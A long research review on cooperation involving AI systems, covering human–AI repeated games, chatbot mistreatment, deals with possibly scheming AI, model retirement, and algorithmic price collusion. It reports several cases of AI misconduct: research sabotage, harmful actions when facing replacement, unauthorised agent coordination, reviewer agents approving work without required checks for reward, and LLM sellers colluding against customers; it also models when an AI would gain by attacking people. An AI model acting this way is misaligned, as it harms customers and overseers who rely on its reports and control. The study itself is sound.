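The model's treatment of the random device is the best evidence for a changed belief about others, because a general habit of withholding money or a selfish self-image would have affected its treatment of the device too. But a changed belief doesn't explain another result from Kumar and colleagues. A model that thinks its users are malicious should help them less, yet the antisocial model helped more with openly malicious requests than the original did, scoring 0.27 versus 0.03 on a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (direct help). It was also slightly less helpful with harmless requests.

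The second antisocial corpus shows that models with the same belief can behave very differently. Models trained on either corpus endorsed the antisocial claims almost unanimously and reported equally low trust. But when they could give money to a person who could not return any, those trained on the original corpus gave $3.02 on average, while those trained on the second gave $9.39. Expected returns cannot explain generosity in this game, so the documents must have changed something besides the belief.

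A changed self-image could partly explain why narrow training affects how a model treats others. Training on the antisocial documents lowered the model's alignment score on open-ended questions from 84 to 23 out of 100, and the model described itself as far more manipulative. The same happened with the second corpus, so descriptions of misbehaving assistants were not the main cause.

To test self-image directly, Kumar and colleagues trained Qwen on documents about misaligned AI. The model did not come to believe that users were antisocial, and it rarely planned to deceive the other agents. Five of the 15 groups that included one such agent sustained the lake for 12 months. But the model's alignment score stayed at 85, so the documents had not made it misaligned by that measure. The comparison shows that text about bad AI has a different effect from text about bad users, but not what a model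 with a changed self-image would do.

The researchers also adjusted the model's internal activity along directions associated with characters such as saboteurs and altruists. This changed transfers in the trust game by at most $0.09, while the gap between the prosocial and antisocial models was $1.66. Self-image, at least as these directions capture it, therefore explains little of that gap. The researchers did not report the same test for lying at the lake or for helping with malicious requests, where self-image is the more likely cause.

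Kutasov and colleagues found clearer signs of self-image in Claude Sonnet 4, which sabotaged research more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Safety training seems to have tied good conduct partly to the character called Claude, since a mere habit of declining should not have depended on the name.

A better test of the three explanations would try a different repair on each of several copies of the antisocial model. One copy would read documents about well-meaning users, another would read stories about honest AI systems, and a third would train on examples of sustainable fishing. If the documents about users restored the model's trust but it kept lying in the fishing task, belief and self-image would need separate repairs. If the fishing examples prevented overfishing but didn't change behavior in the trust game, they would have taught only a habit.

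## The record between people and AI systems

The co-players in the experiments so far were mostly programs or other AI systems. People bring memories of AI systems they have already dealt with to a game, even when the system they are playing with starts with no interaction history.

### Repeated games between people and machines

In 2018, researchers tested S#, a learning algorithm that could send ready-made messages and respond to its partner's. Over three studies, 220 people played 472 repeated games. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Two copies of S# cooperated even more often because, unlike many people, they kept cooperating once they had started and usually did what they had announced.

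Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, infer from this that machines may need to communicate in order to cooperate with people. But the 2018 interface hid whether the partner was a person, and many participants could not tell. In other experiments in their review, people who knew their partner was a machine cooperated less, an effect called the "machine penalty". In one-off games without communication, people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a person, but they cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it.

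Jiang, Wang and Hui (2025) had 30 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, which was described as a person in one session, a rule-based program in another and a language model in a third. When participants thought they faced a person, they cooperated more and were more willing to accept the opponent's attempts to repair relations after a betrayal. Winning back trust after defecting may therefore be harder for an AI system than for a person, though 30 participants are too few to estimate how much harder.

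Anwar and Georgalos ran a larger experiment between March and June 2026, with 234 participants at two British universities. Each participant played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, either against GPT-5.2 or against other participants, and knew which type of opponent they faced. The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0 points, and δ was 0.8. With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation when δ is at least 0.35, and cooperation is risk dominant when δ is at least 0.65.

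| Partner and chat | Participants | Participant cooperated, % | Both cooperated, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| GPT-5.2, chat before the first round | 72 | 84 | 81 |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 54 | 85 | 83 |
| Person, chat before every round | 54 | about 77 | 69 |

A single conversation raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added almost nothing. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in about 90% of games or more, with or without chat, so the conversation mainly changed what people did. When cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first. GPT-5.2 then punished for longer than people did.

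The experiment found no machine penalty once people could talk to their partner. It can't show whether one exists without chat, because no two participants played each other without it. GPT-5.2's 8-point lead over human partners is uncertain because it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero in the last three games, and because the two groups played at different universities and had different amounts of time to chat (120 seconds with GPT-5.2, 40 with a person). The groups with and without chat also came from different universities, but that is unlikely to explain the 35-point difference between them.

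People also appeared to use different strategies against GPT-5.2 than against other people. With chat before every round, the most common strategy against a person was tit-for-tat, at 40%. Against GPT-5.2 it was unconditional cooperation, also at 40%, and tit-for-tat was absent. But GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so some of these apparent unconditional cooperators might have retaliated if provoked. Participants nearly always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish.

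Each game used a new copy of GPT-5.2 with no memory of earlier games, while the participants remembered them. Without chat, the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. Participants may have learned from one copy what to expect of the next, or they may just have learned the game, as people do when they play each other.

### Hostility towards chatbots

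Outside the laboratory, some people insult or threaten the chatbots they use. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) audited 777,453 English conversations with 25 models. The conversations date from April to August 2023 and come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, and from a related demonstration site.

Zeng and colleagues used two detectors. One searched users' messages for patterns such as insults, threats and attempts to override the model's rules. The other was OpenAI's moderation system, which flags toxic content. At least one detector flagged 4.96% of messages, but many of these asked the model to write something toxic and did not attack it. After correcting for such false alarms, the researchers estimate that 0.90% of messages mistreated the assistant. That figure includes attempts at coercion as well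 as insults. It may be too low, since a check of 29 unflagged messages found four cases of mistreatment in this broad sense.

Harassment appeared in 0.54% of conversations with Claude 1 and 7.21% of those with FastChat-T5, a small open model. Most of the variation between models was already present in users' first messages, before the model had replied. Some models attracted hostile users, so a high rate does not show that the model provoked them.

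Hostility also depended on what happened during a conversation. Users were hostile after 3.16% of the assistant's apologies and 1.66% of its other replies. The apologies may have annoyed people, especially as more than half offered no solution, but models also apologise when a conversation is already going badly. Adjusting for whether the user had just been hostile reduced the odds ratio for apologies from 1.56 to 1.25. In conversations with at least 12 user messages, the share containing insults, threats or similar abuse rose from 0.53% at the second message to 1.25% at the twelfth.

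The audit measured what users wrote but did not test whether the models then treated them worse. The data contain no user identifiers, so nobody can use them to track a hostile user across conversations. The data also can't show whether a model trained on these conversations would become more hostile or more wary.

### Three ways mistreatment could have consequences

An insult early in a conversation stays in the model's input, where it can affect every later reply. Such an effect is plausible because many models respond to defection in games by defecting. But an insult, unlike a defection, doesn't lower the model's score, and the developer may have trained the model to stay polite. A direct test would put the same request at the end of a friendly conversation and a hostile one of equal length, then compare the quality of the help.

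An assistant that keeps notes on its users could carry the effect into later conversations with the same person. Its behavior would depend heavily on how the notes are worded. "The user is abusive" could make the assistant suspicious, while "the user got angry after three failed attempts" might lead it to work more carefully. Anwar and Georgalos reset GPT-5.2 before every game, so their experiment didn't test this.

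If a developer trains new models on old conversations, hostile exchanges could affect how those models treat everyone, including people who were always polite. Zeng and colleagues suggest screening users' opening messages as an efficient filter. This screening would catch many prepared attempts to override a model's rules, which are most common at the start, but would miss insults that build up later.

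Published writing that names a particular person can also reach the training data. In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a journalist at *The New York Times*, published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. In 2024 Roose reported that chatbots from other companies made hostile remarks about him. Their developers had probably trained them on some of the many articles about the Bing conversation.

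The case suggests that a person's reputation can pass from one company's system to another's through text. It is weaker evidence that the systems would treat Roose badly. A chatbot asked for its opinion of someone may repeat the tone of text about that person and still help them as well as anyone else. Sending identical requests under Roose's name and under other journalists' names would test whether the systems help him less.

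### What an AI system could gain from cooperating

Developers have far more control over this record than individual users do. Several writers argue that developers should deal honestly with AI systems now, so that systems with goals of their own will have a reason to cooperate later. For this to work, a system must know about the record, believe it and have something to gain from future cooperation.

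*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models a conflict between people and AI systems that match human abilities and have goals people do not share. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone, and an attack by people includes shutting the system down or retraining it. If both attack, each gets 1,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side scores more by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack.

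Promising not to attack doesn't solve the problem, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce the promise. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose small contracts that ordinary courts can enforce. For example, a system might design a vaccine in return for computing power. In their model, each exchange earns each side 3 points, so after 1,667 exchanges each has more than the 5,000 points it could have gained by attacking. To make these contracts possible, Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm.

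The model requires trade to have no known last round. Salib and Goldstein also leave out discounting and suggest that including it would in general only increase the number of exchanges needed. This is too optimistic, because with enough discounting no number of exchanges is enough. If another exchange follows with probability δ, steady trade is worth 3/(1 − δ) points on average, which exceeds the 5,000 points from a successful attack only if δ is above 0.9994. A system that expected its developer to replace it after a few hundred exchanges would do better to attack, if it could win the 5,000 points.

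Even when trade is worth more than attacking, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 points by attacking and nothing by trading. If steady trade is worth 6,000 points, trading is the better choice for a system only if it thinks people are at least 50% likely to trade too. If trade is worth 10,000 points, the required probability falls to one in six. A record of honest dealing could raise the system's estimate above the required probability.

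People also need something to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could remain valuable to AI systems that are better at everything, because the systems would gain by concentrating on what they do best. They accept that this may not last, in which case trade would no longer protect people.

An early AI system may have more to gain from a deal with people than a later one. *Making deals with early schemers* points out that the first systems to secretly pursue their own goals would probably fail to take over by themselves and should expect more capable successors to replace them. A modest but reliable payment could then be worth more to them than a small chance of control.

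### Can a system trust the record?

A system can read about past dealings in its training data or its prompt, but the developer chooses both. Developers also routinely test models in invented situations. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) acknowledges that a model could therefore reasonably suspect that any offer is another test.

Fake offers from developers can lead an AI system to refuse real ones. Suppose a system would lose 10 points by revealing a hidden goal and would receive 50 if the developer's offer were genuine. Accepting is worthwhile if the offer is at least 20% likely to be genuine. If the system can't tell real offers from tests, refusing becomes the better choice once there are more than four fake offers for every real one.

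In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden makes three proposals to deal with this problem:

1. Developers would not deceive AI systems about deals or present them with convincing fake ones. They could still use other invented situations in tests.
2. They would choose a particular string of text and always be honest when it appears in a prompt. Filters would remove the string from users' messages, so that only authorised staff could use it.
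3. They would compensate systems for harm suffered as a result of helping people, especially if someone had deceived them.

Finnveden also judges past experiments by the first rule. In the "sleeper agents" research on models with hidden behaviour, the researchers offered a model something much like a deal and did not follow through when it confessed. In a later experiment, Ryan Greenblatt offered Claude a deal to reveal its misalignment and kept the main commitments, but the prompt contained false statements about how Anthropic trained its models. If a system treats the record as evidence of what type of developer it faces, one broken promise can outweigh several kept ones.

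A developer could forge the whole record. Finnveden responds to this concern that public commitments lead to discussion across the internet, which then enters the training data of later models. A capable model might recognise that so much varied and consistent writing would be hard to fake. Forethought's draft would add internal messages and logs, and would forbid the developer from removing evidence of its violations. It also calls for quarterly compliance reports and protection for whistleblowers.

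None of this gives the system proof. It can't check a cryptographic signature without outside tools, and the developer could tamper with those. Audits help only if the system believes the reports about them. But forging a record takes more work than keeping a few promises, and a generous offer can be worth accepting even if the odds that it will be honored are modest. This argument is weakest for current models, which may not be able to tell genuine discussions from invented ones.

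### Can a developer repay a system it has retired?

An AI system may be gone before the developer can reward it. Each running copy stops when its task ends, and new versions replace old ones within months or years. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* argues that negotiating is riskier for the system than for people, because people keep what they learn from the negotiation while the system by default forgets it.

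One solution is to preserve the system. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models it uses heavily itself, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record their preferences, though it did not promise to act on those preferences. Safety was one reason for these commitments, because in tests some Claude models had taken harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object.

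Anthropic first carried out the full process with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model remained available to paying users. Claude Opus 3 had expressed interest in sharing its reflections, so the company gave it a blog for weekly essays, to run for at least three months. Anthropic has not promised other models the same treatment. The company also admits that a model's answers in these interviews may depend on how much it trusts Anthropic.

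Anthropic's commitments on model retirement add to the record between people and AI systems, but they do not reward good conduct, because the company keeps a model's weights however the model behaves. They could still make a model less inclined to resist retirement if it values the chance of running again. That chance is uncertain, since Anthropic has promised to store the weights but has not promised to run them.

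Compensating the stored weights may also miss the system that accepted the deal, which might be better described as one copy with a particular prompt and history. Forethought's draft therefore has the developer save the prompts and context from experiments that deceive models, along with the weights. Even so, a system that cares only about the coming year gains nothing from compensation decades later. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends prioritizing deals that both sides can complete and check in the near term, which avoids most of the problem.

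### What if incentives make no difference?

The argument so far assumes that an AI system weighs what it could gain. Training may instead have given it habits that no offer would change. Results from the repeated games support this objection for some models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, whose behavior did not respond to changes in the continuation probability.

The *Taxonomy* replies that a system is worth dealing with if it behaves better when people offer it deals and responds to whether they follow through, even if its goals are inconsistent. A developer can test for both responses. Researchers could give one group of copies a record of kept promises and another a record of broken ones, then make both the same offer. If the two groups behaved alike, the record would not be working as an incentive.

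The record could still have an effect through training. *Social Priors* found that documents about people's motives can change how a model treats those people. Accounts of honest or dishonest developers might do the same, even in a model that never considers its own gain, though nobody has shown this.

A system that does respond to incentives may still break its side of a deal. If Anyone Builds It's *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* argues that people should not let an AI system grow into a superintelligence in return for a share of the future, since it probably would not value keeping promises for its own sake. The *Taxonomy* also treats the system's credibility as a barrier, and finds deals most promising when people can immediately check what they receive, such as evidence that the system is misaligned. It is much harder to make a deal for a promise not to seize power, because people could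 usually confirm only later that the system had kept it.

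## When AI systems cooperate at other people's expense

Collusion is cooperation that harms people outside the group, such as customers who pay more because sellers have stopped competing. Sellers can collude without exchanging messages if each can see the others' prices and expects to encounter them again.

### Two sellers and their customers

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them $4 a unit. Every day, 100 customers who value the product at $10 buy one unit each from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Each seller can charge $10 or $8. The table shows the daily profits in dollars, with the seller's own profit first.

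| | Rival charges $10 | Rival charges $8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges $10** | 300, 300 | 0, 400 |
| **Seller charges $8** | 400, 0 | 200, 200 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging $10 is the cooperative move. By the earlier formula for grim trigger, the sellers can sustain the high price if δ is at least (400 − 300)/(400 − 200), or 1/2. Each seller then earns $100 a day more than at $8, and the customers together pay $200 a day more.

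Collusion is harder with more sellers. Suppose *n* sellers can charge any price, and competition would push the price down to their cost of $4. If they all charge $10, each earns 600/*n* dollars a day. A seller that undercuts the others by a cent earns almost $600 that day and nothing afterwards, so collusion requires δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. The threshold is 1/2 for two sellers, 2/3 for three and 3/4 for four.

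The conditions that support beneficial cooperation can also support collusion, because none of them depends on whether customers are harmed. A seller that remembers its rival's last price can punish a price cut. Contractors who bid against a different competitor each time can rely on reputation instead, by sharing a list of those who have underbid others. A cartel, or group of colluding sellers, can punish price-cutters just as the Claude groups in Vallinder and Hughes's study punished free riders.

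### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Naive learners usually drift towards defection, which in a market would mean low prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found that Q-learning sellers could learn to keep prices high instead. Two programs sold similar products, each choosing from 15 prices. Each saw both prices from the previous round and learned to maximise its own long-run profit, with a discount factor of 0.95.

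The researchers measured profits on a scale from 0, the level when each seller maximizes its own profit in a single round, to 1, the level if a monopolist set both prices. The programs earned profits between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on how they learned and explored. At a typical setting, they needed 850,000 rounds to settle. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, profits fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

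To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one trained program to cut its price for a single round. The other program then cut its own price. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, it cut by about 13%, regardless of the size of the forced cut. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the long-run profit of the program that made it, typically by 3–4%. None of the programs learned grim trigger, a strategy that punishes a price cut permanently, probably because random exploration would soon have set off the punishment.

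### Retaliation or incomplete learning?

Many economists use "collusion" only for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding and punishing each other. But a program may also charge a high price because it never discovered that undercutting is more profitable. Waltman and Kaymak's learners, for instance, cooperated even though they had no memory and so could not punish anyone. Customers pay more either way, but a better learning algorithm could correct the program's mistake, whereas it might make retaliation between sellers more effective.

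| Test | If retaliation keeps prices high | If incomplete learning does |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the memory of past prices | Prices fall | Prices can stay high |
| Make sellers care only about the current round | Prices fall | Prices can stay high |
| Force one price cut | The rival retaliates and the cut loses money | The cut can pay off |

In Calvano and colleagues' tests, programs without memory priced almost competitively. Profits also fell to 0.16 when the discount factor was 0.35, just below the grim-trigger threshold of about 0.40.

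Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, however, found high prices among programs that had no memory or gave no weight to future profits. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, attribute this to how those programs explored. The programs started with inflated estimates of what every price would earn and tried each price only until its estimate fell. When memoryless programs explored at random instead, they settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above their cost of 1, compared with a monopoly price of 2.

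Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, also disputes the original result. Lambin reran the 2020 simulation with programs that had no memory and still found prices above the competitive level. In Lambin's explanation, each program estimates what a price will earn while its rival is still experimenting. These estimates persist after the experiments stop, so both programs miss profitable price cuts. Lambin argues that the apparent punishments come from the same learning process and do not cause the high prices. If so, testing how the programs respond to a forced price cut isn't enough to show whether they are colluding.

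The two sides disagree about what happens in the same market when the programs have no memory. The 2023 simulations don't resolve this, because their products were identical and those in the original market were not. Later work shows that incomplete learning can at least be enough to keep prices high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), two copies of UCB, an algorithm that learns only from its own profits, kept prices near the maximum after ten million rounds. Most other standard algorithms ended near the competitive price.

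Another test retrains one program while its rival's strategy stays fixed. In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, the retrained program found a more profitable strategy when the two had been colluding, but not when they had been competing. Finding a better strategy can reveal uncompetitive prices, but it doesn't prove that retaliation sustained them, because retraining would have found nothing better if the rival's punishments had made colluding the best reply.

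### Language models as sellers

Q-learning sellers need hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, which limits their use in real markets, but language models can start setting prices immediately. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested two GPT-4 agents for 300 rounds in a market like that of Calvano and colleagues. The agents saw up to 100 past rounds and kept notes for themselves. They were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion to collude, and could not send messages.

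The researchers tried two prompts, with 21 runs each, in December 2023 and January 2024. In the first, they repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. In the second, they mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. The average price was 1.69 with the second prompt and higher with the first, which brought profits close to a monopolist's. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort averaged 1.79 with the first prompt, compared with a monopoly price of 1.92.

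To test whether fear of retaliation contributed, Fish and colleagues rewound the GPT-4 games and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopolist's markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount, so the loss of the old notes does not explain both effects. Actual retaliation was mild. With the first prompt, when a rival's price was $1 lower, an agent's price in the next round was about 10 cents lower. When agents with different prompts competed, the one whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more than its rival.

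Other studies make it less likely that the models simply failed to find better prices:

- *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) started copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B near the competitive price, and they still came to collude.
- In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), GPT-4 firms held back production while choosing the most profitable level of investment in 99.8% of decisions. Choosing an investment may be easier than predicting a rival, though.
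- *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that model-run firms with several products divided the markets among themselves.

The evidence on patience is mixed. Telling GPT-4 agents that earlier profit was preferable to later profit did not change their average price. But *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that agents given a specific discount factor colluded when it made them patient and priced competitively when it made them short-sighted. Collusion also weakened as the number of sellers rose to five, and language models failed to collude with Q-learners within 1,000 rounds.

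### What the sellers can see

Bichler and colleagues (October 2026) varied the information given to language-model sellers. Sellers that saw a full record of past rounds, including the rival's prices, kept prices near the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices cut the excess over the competitive level roughly in half, and so did replacing the record with a summary. When both changes were combined and sellers made less frequent decisions by assigning probabilities to a list of prices, 13% of the excess remained. Shortening the full record did not lower prices, which fits the theory, since a seller needs only the last price to retaliate.

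When agents had full records and could see the rival's prices, they also discussed the rival in 96–99% of their written plans, compared with 3–6% when they had summaries and could not see its prices.

Hiding information is not a reliable remedy, however. In one 300-round game between two Gemini 3 Flash agents, only one could see its rival's prices. The other learned from its own sales that high prices were still profitable. It usually charged a little less than its rival and earned 71% of the profit in the last 100 rounds. Customers paid an average price of 0.26, although competition would have kept it below about 0.13. The agents kept undercutting each other, so an auditor looking only for stable, matching prices would have missed the harm.

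Mixing different kinds of algorithms doesn't always prevent high prices either. In another single game, a language model faced a simple program that raised its price after every sale and lowered it after a round with no sale. The model matched the program's price from round 3, both made sales, and by round 21 both were charging the maximum.

### Coordination against the people in charge

AI agents can also cooperate at the expense of the people who run them. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents had coordinated with each other without permission during an OpenAI evaluation.

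*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied a milder case, in which pairs of agents checked each other's work. They were supposed to approve it only after seeing a complete record, but the message limit made sending one impossible. A reward favoured approval, and the agents learned to approve without one. Cahyono saved 15 such histories for each of three models and continued them under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents still approved without the required record.

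| Change | GPT-6-Luna, % | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, % | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents' weights stayed the same, so the collusion depended on the record in their input. Replacing one agent prevented renewed collusion less often than wiping both agents' memories. When the reward continued, collusion returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs that kept one experienced agent, compared with 2 of 15 runs with two fresh agents.

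### Can cooperation be selective?

An agent with a selective disposition would cooperate when outsiders benefit and refuse when they are harmed. This is possible in principle if the agent can tell who is affected. Suppose a seller in the $10 and $8 example counts each extra dollar that customers pay as a loss of *w* dollars to itself. It then values mutual high prices at 300 − 200*w* and mutual low prices at 200, so it prefers low prices if *w* is greater than 1/2. The same seller could still share a delivery van with its rival if this cost the customers nothing.

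Training on the players' combined reward made language models cooperate in bargaining games, but here it could teach the sellers to collude, because their combined profit is $600 at the high price and $400 at the low one. Including the customers in the total would not be enough in this example. Customers gain $200 from the lower price and the sellers lose $200, so the total is the same at both prices. The developer would have to give customers' losses more weight than sellers' gains, or prohibit the coordination directly.

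The pricing experiments don't measure whether AI systems cooperate selectively, because high prices always harmed the customers. A model's stated principles are also poor evidence of how it will act. ChatGPT-4 told Fish and colleagues in October 2024 that it would not lead them to collude with other sellers, yet GPT-4 agents had already kept prices high in their experiments. Claude 2.1 made a different kind of error when it abandoned two of three pricing runs over concerns about manipulating prices, although it was the only seller and had nobody to collude with.

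Cahyono's last experiment comes closer to testing selectivity. The agents could now send complete records, and one agent's work contained deliberate faults. Partners that had previously colluded approved the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, so they had not become willing to approve all work. But because the experiment changed both the available evidence and the quality of the work, it can't show whether the agents refused because approval would harm someone.

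A direct evaluation would keep the agents' own payoffs fixed and change only the effect on outsiders. The same four profits could come from raising prices, from a joint improvement that also benefits customers, or from a project that affects nobody else. Suppose three agents cooperated at these rates:

| Agent | Outsiders gain, % | Outsiders unaffected, % | Outsiders lose, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 90 | 90 | 10 |
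| Cooperates regardless | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Rarely cooperates | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A pricing test alone would give the first and third agents the same score, and a test of ordinary cooperation would not distinguish the first agent from the second.

The evaluation would also have to vary the agents' past relationship, since loyalty to a reliable partner might override concern for outsiders. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) found that models went further to protect another model when it was described as having been more cooperative towards them. The evaluation should test each kind of relationship twice, once with the harm stated in the prompt and once with the agent left to infer it. Given Bichler and colleagues' results, it should also vary the form of the record, whether agents can see rivals' moves, and the type of opponent.

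Finally, the test should include the instructions that operators are likely to use. A selective seller that holds the price at $8 earns $200 a day, while a colluding one could earn $300. The selective seller's operator therefore has a reason to add a sentence about maximising profit or to switch to a less selective model.
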